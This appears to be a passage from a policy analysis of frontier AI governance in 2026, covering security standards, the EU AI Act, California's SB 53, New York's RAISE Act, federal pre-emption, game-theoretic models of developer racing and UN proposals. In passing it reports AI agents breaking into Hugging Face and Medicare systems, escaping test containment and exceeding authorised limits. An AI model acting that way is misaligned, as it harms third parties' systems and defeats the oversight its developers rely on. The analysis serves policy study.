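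Britain's standard for consumer devices shows how long this can take. In April 2024, five and a half years after the original code appeared, a law made three of the code's points compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords, and left the other ten voluntary.

International trade law can also give standards force. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member introducing a mandatory technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it, if one exists or is nearly complete. The exception is when the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Peru relied on this rule in 2002, when the EU would not let it sell a Pacific species of fish as sardines. An international food standard allowed the name with a qualifier such as the country of origin, and Peru won.

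The rule has several gaps for frontier AI. It does not oblige any country to regulate. The agreement covers goods, while companies mostly sell access to frontier models as an online service. National security is one of the legitimate objectives, so a government could argue that a standard is too weak to protect it. The standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. ISO and ITU can claim this more easily than ETSI, where European national bodies cast the final votes. ITU's benchmark might therefore carry more weight in a trade dispute than ETSI's standard, even though only ETSI's deals with security. The WTO has also had no working appeals body since late 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

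### Whether the standards reach frontier risks

EN 304 223 has one provision specifically on model weights. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". A 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, is much more specific. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop.

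| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | $1 billion |

"Proportionate" could mean any of the five levels. An auditor who judged this by the weights' value to the company might accept level 2 or 3. Another who considered what a hostile state could do with the weights might demand level 5, which Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach without years of work and government help. The provision therefore fails the basic test of a technical standard, which is that an outsider can check whether it has been met. Other provisions in the same document pass, such as the one requiring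 developers to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

The provisions on access controls and on limiting how fast outsiders can query a model also protect weights. A developer that carried out all 72 provisions conscientiously might reach something like RAND's second level, and perhaps parts of the third. ETSI has a companion specification on how to assess conformity, which could make audits more consistent. But the standard does not specify which attackers to defend against, and nothing in it would oblige a frontier developer to prepare for an attack by a foreign intelligence agency.

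The standard is also weak on agent containment. It requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs and to separate their development environments from other systems. If Anthropic's testers had applied the second rule strictly, they might have noticed that their supposedly sealed machines had an internet connection. But the rule's stated purpose is to keep training data where it belongs, and it does not seem to have been written with escaping agents in mind. The standard recommends but does not require checking logs for unexpected behaviour and using independent security testers. Developers must test models they release to others, but this requirement does not cover the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

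The document almost entirely omits misuse because it treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity, concerned mainly with attacks on the system. Asking a model for help with a biological weapon is not an attack in that sense. The document does say that developers "should" tell users about prohibited uses, but this is unlikely to deter someone seeking that kind of help.

None of this makes EN 304 223 a bad standard. It is a baseline for any organisation that builds or runs AI, including small firms with a customer-service chatbot, which could not reasonably be expected to withstand a billion-dollar spying operation. Standards specifically for frontier models are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute said it would help developers establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but that it was not seeking to mandate requirements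 (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The EU has also set up a consortium to standardise tests of models' hacking abilities, its first such attempt, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

The law may take effect before the standards are ready. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that from 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering. If a company and a regulator disagree about what protection is adequate, either may turn to a published standard, and at present the company could cite the word "proportionate".

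### Company experts and public choices

Companies have an advantage in standards work because they can pay engineers to attend meetings for years and are themselves members of ETSI and ITU. The UK government chose ETSI partly because "it enables industry to have a key role". At the Kyoto workshop, a British official said that small firms, civil society and even governments lacked the money and expertise to take part properly. Companies that help write a requirement have an obvious incentive to favour one that their products already meet.

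Governments can organise their companies too. Stokel-Walker found that Chinese firms and institutions were prominent in ITU's standards programme, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads its work on evaluating models. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American chipmaker Broadcom and chairs ITU's study group on security, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what ITU is.

However, excluding companies would make security standards worse. Only OpenAI knew what its staff had seen its agents do in May 2026, so no official or academic could have drafted a rule in response. Engineers who protect model weights also know which controls work in practice.

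A better remedy is to separate drafting from approval. ETSI already does this for European Standards, which company experts help to write but national bodies approve. The EU went further in 2022 and changed its law so that only national bodies could take the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. The UK code's passage through ETSI suggests that separate approval is not enough, since the final voters changed almost nothing. Public bodies would have to take part earlier, when the committee decides what the standard should achieve. Company engineers are the right people to specify how to log every access to a set of weights. But EN 304 223 also leaves each developer to decide whether those weights should withstand a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency, which is a decision about how much risk the public should bear.

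## How voluntary promises become law

The first laws on frontier AI mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much, although a legislature could make that decision itself. The laws require a company to make the decision, write it down and show it to the public or a regulator. Sixteen companies had promised something very similar in Seoul.

The resemblance supports one theory of how forums without authority can influence law. A forum agrees on a practice and names it, such as a "safety framework", and leading companies adopt it. A legislature can then make the practice compulsory with less political resistance, because those companies have already done most of the work and can hardly claim it is impossible. Drafters can also reuse terms that the industry understands.

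However, legislators might have written the same laws without any summit. Wording copied from a forum's text would support the claim that the forum influenced a law, as would drafters' statements that they worked from that text. A bill that predates a summit cannot have resulted from it.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", by default those trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* lists the main ones as evaluating the model, reducing its systemic risks and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can meet the duties, with a chapter on safety and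 security for the most advanced models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that companies can choose whether to sign the code but must obey the Act either way.

California's SB 53 was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act followed within three months.

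| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a systemic-risk model on the EU market | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same size limits, for models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
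| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The next table follows one Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, through these texts. California and New York share a column because New York used California's language for the framework, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out.

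| Part of the promise | Seoul commitments | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Define when severe risks become "intolerable" | Define measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached | Describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Stop | Neither develop nor deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | No duty to stop |
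| Publish | Publish the framework before the Paris summit | Give the framework to the AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to reduce risk | Publish the framework, with redactions for secrets and security |
| Explain changes | Give reasons in a public update | Record how and why the framework changed | Publish major changes and a justification within 30 days (California) |

The EU code preserves more of the Seoul promise than the American laws do. According to the extract that METR reproduces, its risk tiers have to be measurable, which should rule out undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The code also retains the promise to stop. California and New York require a company to describe how it reviews risks before releasing a model, but they don't require that process to ever prevent a release.

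The American laws make a company's own promises enforceable. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework. If it promises to halt in some situation and then carries on, the state's attorney general can sue. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 had been in effect for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. There is no sign that the law influenced the decision, and SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes it with a justification. The unexplained changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 would now be harder to defend.

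SB 53 also goes further than the Seoul text on models that a company uses internally. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. This requirement could have been relevant to the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control only if death or injury results. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could probably have argued that the Medicare intrusion did not qualify. Even if it had qualified,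 the law would have required OpenAI to notify California's emergency office, not Australia.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. In Seoul, companies agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and California requires them to describe how they use outside assessors. SB 315 also requires companies to protect model weights starting on 1 January 2027.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's is 3%. A company that large might worry more about the publicity of a Californian lawsuit than about the fine.

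### How the EU has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The office is gaining 38 staff, KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports.

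The office first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding requests for information. In one, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead links the figure of 30 to safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right. The office can fine a company for misleading answers, and can run its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient.

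The requests followed the summer's agent incidents, and a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The incidents probably explain the timing, but officials' power to demand answers came from the Act. The requests did not mean that the Commission had found any company in breach. By 11 October it was reviewing the replies and building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it.

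Mistral's record suggests that legal backing can matter. By December 2025 the company had still not published the policy it promised in Seoul, but it did sign the EU code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta published a policy after Seoul but refused to sign the code in July 2025. As a French company, Mistral has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the EU, and the code lets it give its framework to officials without publishing the whole document. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Mistral's conduct has changed.

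### Whether the Seoul commitments shaped the laws

New York's law clearly borrows from California's SB 53, which was adopted earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a 28-word passage on developers "taking due care" that appears word for word in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul said that her state's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

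The link from Seoul to California is weaker. SB 53 and the Seoul text both refer to thresholds and to "unreleased model weights", but both elements were already in use in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The White House commitments of that year included the phrase about weights, and Anthropic had published a policy with thresholds. None of SB 53's sixteen opening findings mentions a summit, though one states that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice".

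The people who worked on the bill mostly credited other sources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) names the EU AI Act, a report by experts Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, and SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, revised the bill to "more closely align" with the experts' report.

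The dates are also evidence against Seoul as the origin. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and EU negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. Seoul is more likely to have influenced the EU code, because experts drafted it after the summit and the Act required officials to take "international approaches" into account. But the experts could have learned about thresholds directly from company policies.

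The summits' influence is clearer in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, which relies repeatedly on the International AI Safety Report to explain cyberattacks, loss of control and the difficulty of legislating before the evidence is complete. The committee's staff chose a summary that came out of the Bletchley summit, though they could have found this material elsewhere.

The Seoul commitments probably made SB 53 somewhat easier to pass. Their deadline had led several companies to publish frameworks by February 2025, so the bill's co-sponsors had more examples to cite that summer. They told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7. Anthropic supported it, but several technology trade groups did not.

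### Whether voluntary promises delay law

The co-sponsors' assurance also supports the opposite argument. If a bill passes because it requires little more than companies already do, voluntary practice may limit how much a legislature dares to require. Promises might even prevent a law from passing. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained how this could happen in 2000, using pollution as their example. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so a company that cleans up a little can leave its critics with too little to gain from a campaign, and so avoid a stricter law at modest cost.

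Some of the American record fits this argument. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and would have banned the release of models with unreasonable risks. When Newsom vetoed it, he pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. SB 53 contains none of these provisions. Legislators removed independent audits from an earlier version of SB 53, cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

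New York's law became weaker in a similar way. Its maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In March 2026, the White House told Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and six months later it obtained a voluntary accord.

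But it is difficult to show that promises caused any of this. In the parts of his veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom does not cite company promises as a reason to wait. He objected that SB 1047 targeted models by size, regardless of use, and lacked an empirical basis. He also wrote that California must not wait for a catastrophe, and he signed SB 53 a year later. Andrews attributes the changes in New York to pressure from the technology industry, which companies could have applied without promising anything in Seoul. Hochul instead objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

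The best evidence against the delay argument is that California's legislature treated the voluntary frameworks as a reason to act. In the same finding where it called them best practice, the legislature said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory. The published frameworks had made it possible to compare companies and see which fell short. Companies that kept their promises also had a reason to want the same rules for competitors that did not.

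The frameworks therefore seem to have influenced what the American laws contain more than whether they passed. But they don't set a fixed limit on that content, since Illinois has added audits. A bipartisan draft in Congress also added audits, with inspections every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### The limits of jurisdiction

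A law binds a developer only where a government has some power over that developer. The AI Act applies to foreign companies only if they offer a model in the EU. The Commission sent information requests to Chinese companies as well, and its main leverage over them is access to the European market. A developer that does not need European customers can stay out of that market. It is also less clear how the Act applies to a model that a company trains and never releases, although such a model can still break into European systems.

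The rules also differ between places. A developer might have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, while the EU might not count it as an incident at all. Another incident might count in the EU but not in either state. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that such differences are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they share much of their wording and put most of their duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

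### Whether Congress will override the states

In the United States, federal law can override state law (pre-emption). SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no frontier AI law that pre-empts state law.

Federal lawmakers and officials have tried several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement that would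 treat some state laws as pre-empted by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) emphasises that none of these executive measures is a statute.

Even without a statute, federal pressure may have had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerned how organisations use AI in important decisions. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version that the privacy group EPIC considers much weaker. Colorado's politicians had their own doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been the deciding factor.

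Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of state laws on frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants the state to require safety protocols, objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

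In November Trahan proposed instead that federal law override only weaker state laws. California's 15-day deadline might then give way to a shorter federal one, while Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal version. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances, but they will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to overturn a veto by Trump.

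## Whether frontier AI can be governed without a body that decides

National laws reach only so far, and in 2026 several governments and companies called for stronger international arrangements, though they disagreed about how much authority to create. Sceptics of the existing forums can put their case in four steps:

1. A few developers, based in a few states, control frontier AI.
2. Each of them gains by moving ahead while the others hold back.
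3. A forum without decision-making power can neither verify what they do nor change what they gain.
4. Such a forum therefore cannot secure restraint.

Restraint here means developing or releasing models more slowly, or with stronger safeguards, than a company would choose if it were only trying to beat its competitors. The conclusion applies only to a forum acting alone, without a legislature later turning its work into law.

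### How few actors control frontier AI

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says that companies build frontier AI systems in the United States, "a little bit in China", and basically nowhere else (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). He infers that other countries have no leverage to force a global conversation.

Leicht is right about where companies build the most capable models, but other governments have more leverage than he allows. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in a large market. The Dutch government licenses exports by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chip factories need to produce the most advanced chips. Neither has used this power to slow a frontier developer, and the United States could retaliate if either tried.

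The concentration may also be temporary. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If developers outside the leading group are that close in capability, an agreement among the leaders would soon have to include them. That would weaken the claim that only a few actors matter, but it would also make restraint harder to secure.

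### Whether developers gain by racing

The leading developers say they would welcome a slowdown if others joined it. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies urged the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Fortune (2026) noted.

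In the summer of 2026, companies did hold back alone, although the evidence above fits the claim that a company loses by doing so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August. The company also paused some other training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. In September, after another agent got past network controls, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised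 limits in internal tests.

No forum had asked for these pauses, and no competitor had promised to pause in return, so the pauses are good evidence that a developer doesn't always gain by continuing.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would give up a lead for the sake of everyone's safety. A company whose agents have broken into other people's systems has selfish reasons to stop and fix the fault, since another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended. The September pause and the shelved release probably cost more, but they too followed problems with the company's own models. Stronger evidence would be a company stopping while its safeguards were working because it thought the whole field was moving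 too fast, but none of the pauses happened for that reason.

The companies also disagree about whether to slow down. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development in September, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted to press on. Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, so it would lose sales in a slowdown whichever developer was ahead.

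### Two games for a pair of developers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when talking could be enough. The two games below are illustrations with invented numbers. In each, two developers choose whether to restrain or race, without seeing each other's choice. Payoffs cover everything a developer cares about, including money and safety, and higher is better.

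| The developer | Its rival | Payoff to the developer in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the developer in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Restrains | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so both developers race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising at a forum to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so each developer still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

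A penalty can change the choice if somebody has the authority to impose it. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a developer that races, the expected penalty is half the full one. It has to exceed the gain of 1, so the full penalty must exceed 2. If the chance of detection is 10%, the full penalty must exceed 10, which is more than twice the best payoff in the game. Governments that can't see much of what developers do would therefore have to threaten punishments they might be reluctant to carry out.

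Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile without any authority. Suppose each developer restrains until the other races, and then races in every later round. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in each later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always *d*, its expected loss is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*), which at least equals the gain when *d* is 50% or more. The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized this kind of reasoning in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

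However, the arrangement depends on each developer being able to see what the other did, and on later rounds that still matter. If a company believed that the first developer whose models can improve themselves would stay ahead permanently, its *d* would be close to zero and the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

The other game takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. Here joint restraint pays 4 and racing alone pays only 3, so a developer prefers to restrain if its rival does. Its worry is that the rival might not. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, then:

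- restraint pays 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average
- racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average

Restraint and racing have equal expected payoffs when *p* is 50%, and above that restraint yields more. Restraint yields 2.2 and racing 2.4 when *p* is 40%, compared with 2.8 and 2.6 when it is 60%. A forum that raised each developer's confidence in the other from 40% to 60% would lead both to switch from racing to restraint, without inspectors or penalties.

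Promises alone may not raise that confidence, though. The economist Robert Aumann explained why in his 1990 paper *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. A developer that intends to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint to persuade its rival to hold back. Developers that intend to race would therefore make the same promises at a summit as those that intend to hold back. To build confidence, a forum needs something that is easier for a restrained developer to provide than for a racing one, such as access for outside evaluators.

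Restraint is also harder to sustain when there are more developers. Suppose a developer has six rivals, and joint restraint fails if any one of them races. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is about 53%, which is barely enough to make restraint the developer's better choice. If each is 85% likely to hold back, the chance falls to about 38%, and racing becomes the better choice.

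### Which game fits frontier AI

Altman's and Amodei's calls for a coordinated slowdown don't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because joint restraint is better than joint racing in both games. A developer that was certain its rivals were holding back would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, and nobody has seen a frontier developer in that position.

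Whether frontier AI can be governed without a body that decides probably depends on the kind of restraint needed. Keeping agents out of other people's systems seems easier than cooperating in either game. OpenAI and Anthropic paused to improve containment without knowing what their rivals would do, which suggests that restraint was in each company's own interest, at least briefly and after a public embarrassment. Because developers have little to gain from such intrusions, a forum could help by spreading good methods and reporting rules.

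A slower pace of development looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, particularly for governments. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. A government that values the lead for its own sake would race even if it were sure its rival had stopped. Companies may care less about leading than governments do, but they operate under those governments. If Amodei is in a stag hunt but one of his rivals is in a prisoner's dilemma, the rival will race whatever he does, so he will do better by racing too.

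Developers' beliefs about the danger can also turn one game into the other. Suppose new evidence convinced a developer in the prisoner's dilemma that racing alone carried a serious risk of losing control of its own models, and it lowered its estimate of the payoff from 4 to 2. It would then prefer joint restraint, which has a payoff of 3, to racing alone. This counts against the claim that a forum cannot change what developers gain. The UN's scientific panel has no authority over OpenAI, but a convincing report could change what OpenAI's managers think is in the company's interest. So far, break-ins by developers' own agents seem to have changed such views far more effectively than reports have.

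A forum can more easily do without its own inspectors if its members have some. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, all without an international mandate. But these organizations depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer planning to race in secret could refuse. Voluntary verification is therefore probably enough to reassure companies that would cooperate if they trusted the others to do the same (a stag hunt), but not enough to catch a company that gains by cheating whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

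### The Security Council debate

Unlike the forums, the UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. France, which held the presidency, brought frontier AI before the Council on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

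Amodei asked governments to cooperate in three areas: narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems for evaluating models and verifying compliance; and international reporting of serious incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, while Yoshua Bengio called for a shared definition of an AI incident. Without one, two countries could count the same break-in differently.

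A ban on AI-designed biological weapons has an advantage over a general slowdown because hardly any developer would gain from breaking it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. A new ban would therefore depend heavily on the verification in Amodei's second request.

The governments were further apart than the companies. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's representative wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and any international dialogue to be between governments and proceed by consensus. Such a dialogue would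 exclude developers and give every government a veto.

The Security Council meeting was a briefing, so members did not vote on any measure. If they had, the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could have blocked it alone. The Council has had the power to decide since 1945, but it can't use that power against a permanent member that objects, and frontier developers are concentrated in two of those members, the United States and China. This is a serious problem for the view that governing frontier AI only requires a body with the authority to decide.

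### The American and Chinese positions

The United States objects to international authority over AI more than to international discussion of it. In New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He told the Security Council in September that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and that international bodies should share good practice so that countries can develop their own expertise. The day before, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

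Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, gave a more practical reason in Singapore in October. He argued that international institutions are slow and bureaucratic, and that trusted partners should share intelligence and act without waiting for a compromise everyone accepts (Lianhe Zaobao's *网安与AI治理路线不同 美重伙伴合作 联合国中国倡全球协调*).

Cairncross has a point about speed, as the slow ratification of the Council of Europe's convention shows. Kratsios is also right that a regulator without technical knowledge can do harm, but his argument applies equally to national regulators. Regulators usually gain that knowledge by testing models and examining incidents, which is much of what supporters of international verification want. The American position also suits the country that is ahead, because any common limit would constrain it the most.

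China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and give development and security equal weight. In Singapore, a Chinese cybersecurity official offered to share information about threats from AI agents and warn other countries of risks. China also voted for the Russian draft that divided a General Assembly committee in November.

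These offers would be more credible if Chinese developers disclosed more, since none of the three that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety policy they promised. China may also support global rules partly because it is behind the United States and would lose less from a common limit on the most advanced models. The offers could still be sincere, but they don't show what China would do if its companies took the lead.

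### What power the four proposals of 2026 would create

| Proposal | Supporters | What it would set up | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | China and 28 other states | A permanent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai | None announced |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 22 leaders at first, later 32 states and the European Commission | Possibly a UN institution for standards and verification | None yet; governments would have to negotiate it |
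| Paris Call for AI Security, November | Six states at first, later 17 or 18, with 10 or 11 developers | Shared evaluations and a public collection of results | None, unless governments make market access depend on it |
| Bridgetown call, November | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados | A multilateral framework for managing AI risks | None; states would adapt the framework to their own systems |

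China's organisation is the only one of the four that governments created through an international agreement. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The state-owned newspaper says the organisation will promote cooperation, narrow the gap in access to AI and keep the technology safe and fair. The article mentions no power to inspect developers or punish members. The agreement could give the organisation a secretariat and a budget, which most forums lack, but its founders seem to have designed it mainly for countries that want access to AI.

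Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their call for global oversight of frontier AI on 21 September. They want developers to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa among the countries whose leaders signed, but does not list the United States, China, Britain or France.

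The boldest request in the Stubb–Støre call is for UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. As its supporters describe it, the institution would not order a developer to stop. The proposal still goes further than the Seoul text, under which each company sets its own thresholds and nobody has to meet when a model crosses one. Governments would have to negotiate the new institution's thresholds, and the signatories have not proposed any.

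Macron's Paris Call for AI Security came out of a meeting of about fifty participants on 9 November, most of whom joined by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed at once, along with companies and civil society organisations, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but their countries were not among the first signatories.

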